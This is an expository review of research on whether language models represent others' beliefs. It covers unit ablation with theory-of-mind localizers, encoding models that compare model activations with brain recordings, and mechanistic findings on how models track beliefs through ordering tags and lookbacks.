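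Removing the top 2% of units instead of 1% made the models differ even more. Mistral-7B's false-belief score fell to 40% without its belief units and 67% without random ones, as expected if the belief units were specialized. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse, scoring 90% without its belief units and 60% without random ones. Each model had only three random sets, so one unlucky set could have strongly affected the average. Perhaps some of Qwen's random sets included a few units essential to almost everything the model does.

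The belief units were also scattered across the layers, whereas the language units were clustered. AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that twenty stories were too few. They don't report how the models did on other tasks with the belief units disabled, so the second condition remains untested.

### The same stories in larger models

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with better controls. They tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The localizer again had ten belief stories and ten photograph stories. For each model, the researchers compared the top 1% of units with the lowest-ranked units and with 15 random sets. The vision-language models did only mathematical tasks with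 pictures, so the results on beliefs come from the 11 language models.

Jamaa and colleagues tested these models on ToMi, on the longer stories of OpenToM and on FanToM, in which several characters hold a conversation and some miss part of it. On all three benchmarks, removing the top units did not, on average, lower accuracy significantly more than removing the controls, so the first condition was not met.

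A second localizer contrasted hard sums with easy ones. In people, this contrast picks out the multiple-demand network, a set of mostly frontal and parietal regions that become more active as a task gets harder. Jamaa and colleagues found that removing the units this localizer identified lowered the models' scores on all three belief benchmarks more than removing the belief units did. If a model had a separate set of units for beliefs and the belief localizer had found it, removing those units should have lowered the scores more. Following a long story with several characters is demanding in itself, so the arithmetic localizer may have identified units that help with any difficult question.

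The results for the arithmetic units were also weak. On a benchmark of mathematical problems, removing the lowest-ranked units hurt performance more than removing the top-ranked ones. This suggests that the problem is at least partly the method, and not only how models represent beliefs. Jamaa and colleagues suggest two causes: the sets of stories were too small and narrow, and the researchers looked only at each layer's output, not at the calculations inside it.

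### More stories and more localizers

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, addressed the first of these problems. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new stories and questions modelled on material from four human imaging studies, with 100 for each of 14 conditions. One group of stories covers false beliefs and desires, with photographs, descriptions and physical causes as controls. Another is about deceptive and ironic remarks, and a third is about people who knowingly cause harm. The fourth uses games with money. In one of these, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. The belief question and the control question both follow this same story. The first asks what Ben thinks Nora was doing, and the second asks how much money he ends up with.

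The team built eight localizers from these materials and applied them to 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They kept only units that passed a significance test, up to 1% of the model, and used the least selective units as the control. They tested each model on 19 to 24 sets of questions about mental states and about pragmatics (understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words). They mainly wanted to know whether models use the same units for both.

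Three of the localizers used a stricter rule from brain imaging, the minimum statistic. The simple method pools all the belief and desire stories and compares them with all the controls at once. The strict method compares each kind of target story with each kind of control separately, and gives the unit its lowest score:

*m*ᵢ = min over *j*, *k* of *t*(*i*, *T*ⱼ, *C*ₖ)

where *i* is the unit, *T*ⱼ is one set of target stories and *C*ₖ is one set of controls. Suppose a unit responds to any mention of a person. Belief stories might score 9 against photographs and objects, but about 0 against descriptions of people. Pooling would still give the unit a high *t*, because most of the controls are not about people, while its minimum would be about 0. Saxe and Kanwisher added descriptions of people to their imaging experiment for the same reason.

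The two methods led to no credible difference in damage. One reason may be that the researchers ranked units by the absolute value of *m*. A unit with scores of 5, 5, 5 and −8 has a minimum of −8, so it would rank ahead of a unit that scores 6 in every comparison. This ranking could select units that fail one comparison badly, which the minimum is meant to prevent.

### How large the effect was

Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the selected belief units lowered performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 in log odds (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). This drop was 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) larger than the drop from removing control units, which were chosen for having no preference. Log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. A model with 70% correct has log odds of 0.85, so the average drop of 0.25 would leave it at 0.60, or 64.5% correct. Removing the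 control units instead would leave it at about 66%, a difference of between one and two percentage points.

This average hides large differences between the localizers. An asterisk marks a loss whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Localizer | Loss on theory-of-mind tasks | Loss beyond the control's | Loss on language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in money games | 0.59* | 0.49* | 0.36* |
| False beliefs and desires, simple | 0.34* | 0.27* | 0.20 |
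| False beliefs and desires, strict | 0.26* | 0.14 (borderline) | 0.18 |
| All four groups of stories | 0.22* | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Moral intent | 0.19* | −0.11 | 0.08 |
| Deception and irony, simple | 0.14* | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| False beliefs, desires, deception and irony, strict | 0.14* | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| Deception and irony, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.03 |

Only the three localizers at the top did more damage than the control, and all three use questions about what someone believes or wants. For the money games, a model that scored 70% would fall to 56%, compared with 68% for the control. This is the best evidence so far that a localizer can find units that matter for belief tasks. But the same units also mattered for the two language benchmarks, which test grammar and whether one sentence follows from another.

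The second condition was not met overall either. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that removing the units would lower performance on pragmatics more than on these language benchmarks, but the data didn't credibly support this. The interval was wide (−0.07 to 0.41), partly because there were only two language benchmarks.

The clearest problem came from a follow-up that tested 13 of the models on entity tracking. The task was to read a description of several boxes and their contents, then state what was in one of them, which doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Removing the belief units impaired entity tracking about as much as it impaired the theory-of-mind tasks. For most of the localizers, including the top three in the table, entity tracking suffered the most of any task. Questions about analogies were less affected or showed no consistent pattern, so the units weren't equally important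 for every kind of reasoning.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may rely partly on entity tracking. This makes sense, because nobody can work out where Tom thinks the jar is without knowing where it was when he left. Photograph stories also require entity tracking, so comparing belief stories only with photograph stories should remove much of its effect. But photograph stories were only one of four kinds of control in the simple localizer, and a description of a yellow raincoat or of how penguins swim contains no changes to track. The localizer may therefore have selected some units because they track changes in a story, rather than because they represent what someone thinks about those changes.

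The stories also need checking. Tsvilodub and colleagues found the wording broadly similar to that of the originals, except for the descriptions of people, but nobody has tested whether the stories activate the theory-of-mind network in volunteers in a scanner. The researchers acknowledge this, and say their conclusions can't be translated directly into claims about how human-like the models' organization is.

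### Why the studies disagree

The number of stories is probably the most important difference. If a unit's average values for the two kinds of story differ by *d* standard deviations, its expected *t* with *n* stories of each kind is about

*t* ≈ *d*√(*n*/2)

A unit with *d* = 0.5 has an expected *t* of 1.1 with ten stories and 3.5 with 100. Some units with no preference score high by chance, so reaching the top 1% takes a *t* of about 2.6 with ten stories and 2.3 with 100. A unit with a real but moderate preference would therefore usually be left out in the first two studies and selected in the third. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked that their units were stable by repeatedly selecting them from 90% of the stories and testing them on the rest. With the simple belief localizer, the difference held in at least eight of ten repetitions. The held-out stories came from the same source, so the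 units could still be responding to some pattern in GPT-5's writing.

Individual units' preferences for belief stories may be much smaller than half a standard deviation. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, trained a model whose units have positions on a flat sheet, so that units with similar responses end up near each other. The units identified using belief stories had a selectivity of only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 1.39 for language and 0.54 for difficult arithmetic. If units in ordinary models have similarly weak preferences, about 500 stories of each kind would be needed to give such a unit an expected *t* of 2.3. The weak preference would also help explain why language units are so much easier to find. The paper's causal tests concern visual categories such as faces, not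 beliefs.

The larger number of stories can't be the whole explanation, because the localizers for moral intent and for irony also had 100 stories per condition and did no better than the control.

The studies also chose units differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by positive *t*-values, so every unit on the list responded more to belief stories than to controls. Tsvilodub and colleagues ranked by absolute value, which also includes units that respond more to the controls. They also read each unit's value at the last token before the answer, when the answer depends on whatever the model has worked out about the character. Averaging over the whole text weights every token equally and may dilute a brief response to the belief.

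The scoring method also affects the results. If scoring compares the probabilities of two answers, a badly damaged model still gets about half the questions right by chance. It might give "bowl" a probability of 0.002 and "drawer" 0.001, and earn a point for an answer it would almost never write. Jamaa and colleagues instead had the model write its answer, so a model that produces "foxfool" fails even if it would have given the correct option a higher probability than the other. Written answers are closer to real use, but they are sensitive to any damage that stops a model from following instructions. Disabling random or low-ranked units can also cause such damage, which could hide a small loss specific to beliefs.

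The two later studies may also conflict less than they appear to. An average excess of one or two percentage points can be credible in an analysis of 20 models, eight localizers and about 20 sets of questions, but a comparison across 11 models would probably miss it. The arithmetic result still needs explaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't test units from an arithmetic localizer, so their experiment can't show whether disabling the belief units would have done more damage than disabling the arithmetic units.

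### Choosing units by their effect on the answer

A localizer picks units that distinguish two kinds of story, whether or not the model uses the difference. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose units in a way that takes the answer into account. They wrote pairs of nearly identical texts with different right answers, and gave each unit the score

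(*z*_original − *z*_alternative) × ∂*L*/∂*z*

where *z* is the unit's value for each text. The last factor is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the unit would change the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose one unit has the values 9 and 1 but a gradient of 0. A localizer would rank it highly, but here its score is 0, because changing it slightly has no effect on the answer. A unit with the values 3 and 1 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 1.

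The study covered 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The units were inside the layers rather than at their outputs, which is where Jamaa and colleagues had suggested looking. For each task, Han and colleagues disabled the top 0.1% of units and measured how much performance on the other 45 tasks fell, which directly tests the second condition.

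The researchers gave the units the values they would have had for the alternative text, instead of setting them to zero. Zero may be far outside a unit's normal range, so zeroing can cause damage unrelated to the unit's function. Swapping the values avoids this but pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so the losses tend to be larger.

Removing a language task's units in this way lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points, but on tasks in other areas by less than half a point. For formal reasoning, the losses were 32.0 points within the area and 3.0 outside it, and for physical reasoning they were 16.0 and 4.1. Social reasoning showed the weakest effect of the four, with losses of 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference in the expected direction but not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Removing units from the other areas also lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7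 points, nearly half the loss from removing social units. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried zeroing, and the social losses shrank to 1.5 and 0.6 points. This may be another reason the earlier studies, which all used zeroing, found so little.

Tasks in one area share vocabulary, which could make their units overlap even if the model did no reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails nearly all the others. The same analysis separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. So the finer grouping in the larger models seems to depend on those models being able to do the tasks.

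However, most of the nine social tasks are about emotions, social roles and norms, and only one asks what someone believes. In that task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside, and the model has to decide whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali is never mistaken, so the model can answer from the candle's real position alone.

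## Predicting brain activity from model activations

An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations for the same text. If its predictions are good, the activations contain some information that also affects the brain's response. This method compares the two systems directly, unlike ablation, which can show which units a model needs but involves no brain recordings. Researchers have built many encoding models for the brain's language regions but very few for the theory-of-mind network.

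### From activations to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. People read or hear a text in a scanner, which gives each voxel's response to every sentence or every couple of seconds.
2. The researchers run the same text through a language model and take the activation vectors from one layer. They combine the vectors that belong to one brain measurement, for example by averaging over a sentence's tokens.
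3. Using most of the text, they fit a regression that predicts a voxel's response from the units' values.
4. They apply the regression to the text they held back, and correlate its predictions with the actual responses.
5. They divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest score the recordings allow.

Step 3 usually uses ridge regression. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, write it as

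*ŵ* = arg min over *w* of ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + *α*‖*w*‖²

where *y* holds one voxel's responses, *X* holds the units' values for each stimulus and *w* holds the weights. The first term is the prediction error, and the second is the same kind of penalty on large weights as in the classifiers Jamali, Williams and Cai trained. It is needed here because each participant saw only 720 to 1,080 stimuli, while a layer can have several thousand units.

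With a single unit, the solution is *w* = Σ*xy* / (Σ*x*² + *α*). Suppose the unit's values for two sentences are 1 and −1, and the voxel's responses are 2 and −2. With no penalty (*α* = 0), the weight is 4/2 = 2, which fits the responses exactly. With *α* = 2, the weight is 4/(2 + 2) = 1, which shrinks the predicted responses to 1 and −1.

For step 4, suppose the voxel's responses to four held-out sentences are 2, 1, 4 and 3, and the predictions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0.6. Real scores are usually far lower because a voxel's signal is so noisy, and step 5 is meant to allow for this. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from everyone else's, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. Then

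corrected score = raw correlation / ceiling.

A raw correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.69 when divided by a ceiling of 0.144, but only 0.18 when divided by a ceiling of 0.559. In both cases the model accounts for 1% of the variance in the recordings.

The table shows the corrected scores AlKhamissi and colleagues report for SmolLM2-360M, a small model, after training on 4 trillion tokens. Multiplying each score by its ceiling gives the approximate raw correlation.

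| What people read or heard | Ceiling | Corrected score | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (fMRI, two experiments) | 0.086 and 0.144 | 1.05 | About 0.1 |
| Sentences, one word at a time (electrodes on the brain) | 0.222 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Separate six-word sentences (fMRI, averaged over voxels and people) | 0.559 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Eight fairy tales and short stories (fMRI) | 0.178 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
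| Two spoken stories (fMRI) | 0.181 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A score can exceed 1 because the ceiling is only an estimate, and a model can predict someone's brain activity better than a few other people's noisy recordings do. The five corrected scores average 0.54 but vary widely. The model did worst on stories, the material most like the story about Tom and the jar.

Ceilings also depend on which voxels researchers keep. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) selected the most reliable voxels from the smaller of the two passage experiments and used a ceiling of 0.32 instead of 0.144. The best corrected score was 0.65, or about 0.21 before correction. Dividing that uncorrected score by 0.144 would give 1.44. Corrected scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

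### Comparing distances instead

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the brain with a model without using regression. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the brain's two responses are and how different the model's two activation vectors are, then correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose the brain's distances are 0.3 for bird and seafood, 0.8 for bird and table, and 0.9 for seafood and table, while the model's are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. The correlation is above 0.99, even though voxels and model units measure different things.

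RSA fits no weights, so it can't overfit the way a regression can. But it also has no way to down-weight units unrelated to the brain's response, and a few units with large values may dominate the distances.

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the measures by giving trained models random sequences of tokens instead of the text people had read, which should make a useful score fall sharply. The regression score separated real text from random tokens best, and RSA did so less well. A related measure, centered kernel alignment, gave similar scores for real text and random tokens, and gave untrained models higher scores than trained ones.

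### Models that outgrow the language network

The same study followed eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through 34 stages of training on 300 billion tokens. At each stage, the researchers picked 128 units with a language localizer and used them to predict activity in the brain's language network.

Brain scores hardly changed for the first 128 million training tokens, then rose steeply and levelled off at around 8 billion. Scores on two sets of grammar tests followed a similar pattern. Scores on six tests of world knowledge and of physical, social and commonsense reasoning kept rising long afterwards, with no matching rise in brain scores. Grammar scores predicted brain scores significantly better than reasoning scores did (*p* < 0.002). AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly represents the form of language, and that models outgrow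 it as they gain wider abilities.

They found a similar separation in behaviour. Early in training, models that predicted the next word better had higher brain scores, as did models whose surprisal more closely matched the time 180 people took to read each word. Both relationships faded after about 2 billion training tokens. Larger models were no better at predicting brain activity when the comparison used the same number of units from each model.

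*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports this account with a different measure, the gap between how well a model predicts activity in the left and right hemispheres. The gap emerged between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, just as the model began to write well-formed prose, and didn't track the model's scores in mathematics or commonsense reasoning.

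Still, two curves that rise early and then flatten will correlate whether or not one explains the other. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested SmolLM2-360M, from another model family. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, its grammar score stayed at about 0.8, its reasoning score rose from 0.52 to 0.57, and its brain score rose from 0.50 to 0.54, with some dips. This result doesn't favour grammar over reasoning as an explanation for the brain score. The plateau is also well below the ceiling for most of the recordings, so the language network may contain a good deal that these models don't capture.

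A model could therefore get much better at working out what Tom thinks without any change in its score for the language network. If language regions pass the content of a belief on to the rTPJ, as Casto and colleagues propose, researchers need to look for a match in the rTPJ.

### Concepts and single neurons

Models can also predict activity outside the language network. Ryskina and colleagues used recordings of 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird" or "emotion", in three forms: a sentence, a cloud of related words and a picture. They measured how consistently a voxel responded to the same concepts in all three:

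*C* = ⅓ [*r*(sentences, pictures) + *r*(sentences, word clouds) + *r*(word clouds, pictures)]

Each *r* is a correlation across the 180 concepts. A voxel has a high *C* if, for example, it responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in whatever form they appear. Consistent voxels clustered in the left hemisphere, in the temporal lobe, the lower frontal lobe and the visual areas on the underside of the brain.

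Ryskina and colleagues tested 15 models, some trained only on text and others on text and images. All the models predicted activity in these areas, and did so better where consistency was higher, even in places that responded only weakly to language. The researchers also found a significant match using RSA. They suggest that the models may represent meaning independently of whether it comes from words or pictures.

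The concept's name appeared in bold next to every picture, so a voxel that responds to the printed word "bird" would look consistent too. Concepts are also much simpler than beliefs. A model could represent "jar" and "table" just as the brain does without representing where Tom thinks the jar is.

In a study published in *Nature* in June 2026, Cai and colleagues recorded single neurons across the frontal and temporal lobes while people produced speech, and used language models to identify what the neurons responded to. Some neurons tracked parts of speech or the grammatical relationships between words, and others tracked the structure of the whole sentence. The study examined language, not beliefs, but it is relevant to voxel-based comparisons because what single neurons represented differed from what the field potentials around them showed, and fMRI follows field potentials more closely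 than spikes.

### Word position, word rate and slow signals

A high score doesn't show which information in the activations produced it. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) raised the possibility that much of this information is trivial, such as a sentence's length or its position in a passage. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dozens of models and three sets of recordings from an influential 2021 study (the passages, word-by-word sentences and fairy tales in the table above).

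Their first objection is to how researchers split text into training and test sets. The 2021 study shuffled the sentences, so one sentence of a passage could be in the training set and the next in the test set. In the passage experiments, sentences began eight seconds apart, so the blood response to one hadn't died away when the next appeared. Neighbouring measurements therefore resemble each other whatever the sentences mean.

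To see how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that encodes only which passage a sentence belongs to and which sentences are close together. When sentences were randomly split between training and test sets, this baseline predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When the researchers held back whole passages instead, the baseline's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT-2 XL's score also fell but stayed above zero.

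Even with whole passages held back, a second baseline did well. It contains the position of a word or sentence and, for the fMRI recordings, the number of words per measurement. For the passages, the researchers added GloVe, which gives every word a fixed vector whatever the context. They calculated the share of GPT-2 XL's prediction that a baseline accounts for as

1 − (*R*²_both − *R*²_baseline) / *R*²_GPT

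where *R*² is the share of variance explained. If GPT-2 XL explains 5% of the variance, the baseline 4.5% and the two together 5.2%, GPT-2 XL adds 0.7 points, and the baseline accounts for 1 − 0.7/5 = 86% of its prediction. The actual results were as follows.

| Recordings | Accounted for by closeness in time (shuffled text) | Accounted for by position, word rate and word vectors (whole passages, sentences or stories held back) | Where GPT-2 XL added significantly to the second baseline |
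|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | Over 80% | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Word-by-word sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% (position only) | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Fairy tales | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% (no word vectors) | None of 60 regions |

Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL predicted. Some researchers had taken untrained models' high scores as a sign that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is naturally brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics apart and still found that untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones, but separating topics doesn't remove information about position. They also found that an untrained model scored highest when its design included position codes, which fits Hadidi and colleagues' explanation.

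Unlike position and word rate, fixed word vectors capture the meanings of words, which are part of language. A score that comes from them is therefore genuine, but it doesn't depend on context, and beliefs do. "Tom leaves, then you move the jar" and "You move the jar, then Tom leaves" contain the same words but give Tom different beliefs. Only the part of a score that goes beyond position, word rate and fixed word vectors could reflect what Tom thinks, and in these recordings that part was very small.

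Hadidi and colleagues also found that many different models score alike. Left-to-right models did no better overall than two-sided models, which use the words on both sides, or than recurrent networks, which process text differently. Apart from the models with fixed word vectors, which did worse, a model's rank on one set of recordings did little to predict its rank on another. The original finding that better next-word predictors have higher brain scores no longer held. Left-to-right models significantly beat two-sided ones in 51% of comparisons on the passages when the researchers used the last token of each sentence, but in fewer than 10% when they averaged over tokens. A high brain score therefore isn't enough to identify the computation a model performs.

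### Replies and newer controls

*Open reviews* (2025), a page of comments on other researchers' papers, responded to an early version of this work. It accepts the criticism of shuffled text but warns against applying it to the whole field. Many groups had long held out continuous stretches of text or entire stories for testing, and some had included word rate in their regressions since 2016. The three datasets are also unusual and small, with five to ten people each. The link between next-word prediction and brain scores has appeared in other data, including fMRI recordings of 100 people.

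The published paper is largely consistent with this. Hadidi and colleagues found that only one of 28 studies using other recordings shuffled its text. They limit their conclusions to the three datasets they analysed, and note that small samples disadvantage large models, because a regression with thousands of units overfits more easily than one with a few simple features.

Parra replied to the broader worry that any network of this design would score well. Three models trained on proteins instead of text showed no match with the brain. Removing the position codes from language models lowered their scores by up to 0.4. He takes this as evidence that sentence structure matters, since a model without position codes has trouble distinguishing who did what to whom. But the scores would also fall if they had depended on position itself rather than sentence structure.

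A more direct approach is to change the brain score and see what else changes. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still modelling language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that still matched brain activity. This suggests that the match involves something useful for language, though it gives no information about beliefs.

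Newer studies include such controls. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) used 150 recordings of people listening to stories. Its predictors measured how much each word contributed to a model's prediction of the next word. The highest score, about 60% of the ceiling, was in the primary auditory cortex. The model had never processed sound, so this result was suspicious. The study therefore compared a regression using only loudness, sound frequencies and word rate with one that also included the model's predictors. The second explained more variance, so the match wasn't entirely due to the sound or pace of speech.

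### What has been measured in the theory-of-mind network

AlKhamissi and colleagues considered testing the theory-of-mind network but decided against it. The texts used in the public recordings don't reliably engage the network, so people's responses there have little in common and the ceiling is very low. With a ceiling of 0.02, a raw correlation of 0.01 becomes 0.5 when divided by the ceiling, and an error of 0.01 in either number can double the result or reduce it to zero.

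*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) reports the most relevant measurement. Eight people heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a high-resolution scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a small number of active features from a long list. Each feature tends to respond to something a person can name, such as scenery or questions. The regressions for each voxel used an average of 18 of the roughly 32,000 features and predicted its response about as well as the full activations did. Every regression also included surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are, and some voxels responded to little else.

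Lepori and colleagues then looked at voxels that responded reliably to the sentences, but not to how difficult or abstract they were. They found a group of 32 that shared ten features, including emotions and relationships, people taking part in events, and possessive pronouns. They searched another 1,490 voxels from across the left hemisphere for the same profile. In five of the eight participants, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80%) were in the area where Dufour and colleagues' map places the left TPJ. Among voxels that the ten features predicted well but with a different profile, 20 of 86 (23%) were in that area.

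The search didn't favour the TPJ, which makes this result hard to dismiss. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so the evidence is closer to five observations than 178. The other three participants had almost no matching voxels. The participants didn't do a theory-of-mind localizer, so the map shows only where the region usually is. The analysis also left out the right hemisphere, including the rTPJ.

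It's also unclear what the voxels respond to. The profile includes people's feelings, their actions, and words like "his" and "their". Descriptions of people's looks don't especially engage the TPJ, so these voxels may respond to thoughts and feelings. Sorting the 200 sentences by whether they mention a mental state would be one way to find out.

Other evidence is less direct. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* examined the parts of stories for which GPT-2 XL's activations predicted people's brain responses poorly. These parts mainly involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training on these themes improved the predictions. GPT-2 XL is an old model, though, and newer ones may already predict these responses somewhat better.

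*Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models* (Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) used model activations to predict the brain activity of 32 people playing video games, holding back one scanner run at a time for testing. Asking the models to reason about the game or choose a move improved the predictions more in frontal and parietal regions than in early visual ones. The parietal regions included the angular gyrus, which overlaps the area usually called the TPJ. But without such instructions, the correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged only about 0.03 across the brain, and playing these games doesn't require working out what anyone believes.

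No published encoding study seems to use false-belief stories to predict activity in the theory-of-mind network. *Linguistics and human brain*, a review, similarly notes that there is little work on pragmatic reasoning and how people convey their intentions.

Running the standard localizer stories through an encoding model wouldn't fill the gap. In Saxe and Kanwisher's experiment, the TPJ's signal rose 1.6% for belief stories and 0.7% for photograph stories. If responses within each kind of story had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, a predictor with only two values, one for each kind, would correlate at 0.71 with the region's responses. Almost any language model can distinguish a story about Tom from one about a photograph, so it could score very well without representing where Tom thinks the jar is.

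In a convincing test, model activations would have to predict differences in brain response among the belief stories themselves. The false belief tends to arise near the end of a story, so the test would need to control for position as well as word rate and surprisal. It would also need a separate brain response for each of many stories. AlKhamissi and colleagues call for new recordings of this sort, with material chosen to engage regions outside the language network.

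## How models track beliefs, and what is known of the brain's method

A language model could predict activity in the rTPJ very well and still work out Tom's belief through different steps than a person does. To show a shared mechanism, researchers would need to describe the steps on both sides and compare them. They now have a fairly detailed description of how a few language models do this for very short stories. For the brain, they have proposals about the kind of computation, but no circuit described in comparable detail.

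In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found that a simple classifier could decode a character's belief with over 80% accuracy from a small group of components in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. Pushing the activations in a direction found this way raised the model's score on one set of false-belief questions from 33% to 66% but lowered its true-belief score from 95% to 85%.

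In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a model gets from the story to the answer.

### Tags and lookbacks

A model processes the story before the question, so at that stage it has no information about which fact it will need. Prakash and colleagues found that models handle this by using two copies of a tag. The model stores one copy, the address, beside a piece of information and moves the other, the pointer, to the token where it will need that information. When the pointer and address match, the model retrieves the information stored beside the address. The researchers call this a lookback.

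The tags, called ordering IDs, record order of appearance. In one of the stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Bob gets the tag "first character", the bottle "first object" and the beer "first drink", whatever their names are.

Attention does the matching. This is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. It computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* from every token's vector, and the weight that token *t* gives to an earlier token *s* is

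*α*(*t*, *s*) = exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ₛ/√*d*) / Σᵤ exp(*q*ₜ·*k*ᵤ/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and *u* runs over all the tokens within reach. Token *t* then receives the other tokens' values in these proportions. In a lookback, the pointer determines the query and the address determines the key.

Suppose a tag is 1 for "first" and −1 for "second", and an address lists the character's tag and then the object's. The address at "beer" is (1, 1) and the one at "coffee" is (−1, −1). A question about Bob and the bottle produces the pointer (1, 1). Its dot products with the two addresses are 2 and −2, so with *d* = 2 about 94% of the weight goes to "beer". A question about Bob and the cup produces (1, −1), which matches neither address. The right answer is "unknown", because Bob didn't see what Carla did.

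### One story, token by token

The table shows how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, processes the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model produces its reply from the vector at the colon.

| Token | Layers | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| "Bob" and "bottle" in the story | 20–34 | The tags "first character" and "first object" |
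| "beer" | 33–38 | Copies of both tags as an address, with the tag "first drink" beside them |
| "Carla", "cup" and "coffee" | The same | The same, with "second" in place of "first" |
| "Bob" and "bottle" in the question | Up to 34 | The tags again, on their way to the colon |
| The final colon | About 34 | The pointer "first character, first object", which matches the address at "beer" |
| The final colon | 34–52 | "First drink", fetched from "beer" |
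| The final colon | After 56 | The word "beer" itself |

The model uses two lookbacks. In the first, a match at about layer 34 retrieves only a tag. In the second, between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that tag as a pointer to retrieve the word.

Prakash and colleagues found evidence for this detour by running the model on two texts. The first is the same story with a question about Carla's cup, to which the answer is "coffee". In the second, Carla acts before Bob and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". They then copied the vector at the final colon from the second run into the first. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases they tried. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both texts. Beer is the first drink in the original story, as tea is in the second, so the vector copied at these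 layers must have held "first drink" and not yet the word "tea".

The researchers tested the earlier steps in similar ways. The model named the other drink when they gave "beer" and "coffee" the vectors those words would have had if Bob and Carla had acted in the opposite order. Swapping the tags at the characters and objects had the same effect, but only if they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. If they let those vectors update, the model kept its original answer, as expected if both halves of the ticket change together.

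Copying a small part of the vector was enough. With *h* for the vector at one token and *W* for a matrix that picks out the chosen part, the new vector was

*h*_new = *Wh*_second + (*I* − *W*)*h*_original

The chosen part is a set of directions, each of which can involve many units, so a localizer that tests one unit at a time could miss the tags entirely.

### Who can see whom

If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates another tag at the sentence about who can observe whom, and uses it to retrieve information about the observed character.

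To test this, they copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which neither could. Replacing only the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, while replacing only those at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither replacement changed the answer alone, but making both together did. This would be expected if the tag had split into a pointer and an address, so that replacing only one left them mismatched. The tag may fetch Carla's order tag, which would make her facts available for questions about Bob, but the paper calls this speculative.

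Steele and colleagues showed how strongly models' answers depend on what an observer sees by changing only the text of a story. In their stories, a cup is painted twice. Changing which painter the observer saw switched the answer about her belief to the other colour in about 99% of cases, in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

At the question, one set of directions selects the believed colour and a different set selects the real one. Removing the first set from OLMo-2-7B cut correct belief answers from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. This selection doesn't happen where the model stores the colour. There, directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief were roughly 90% as effective at controlling the answer about the real cup.

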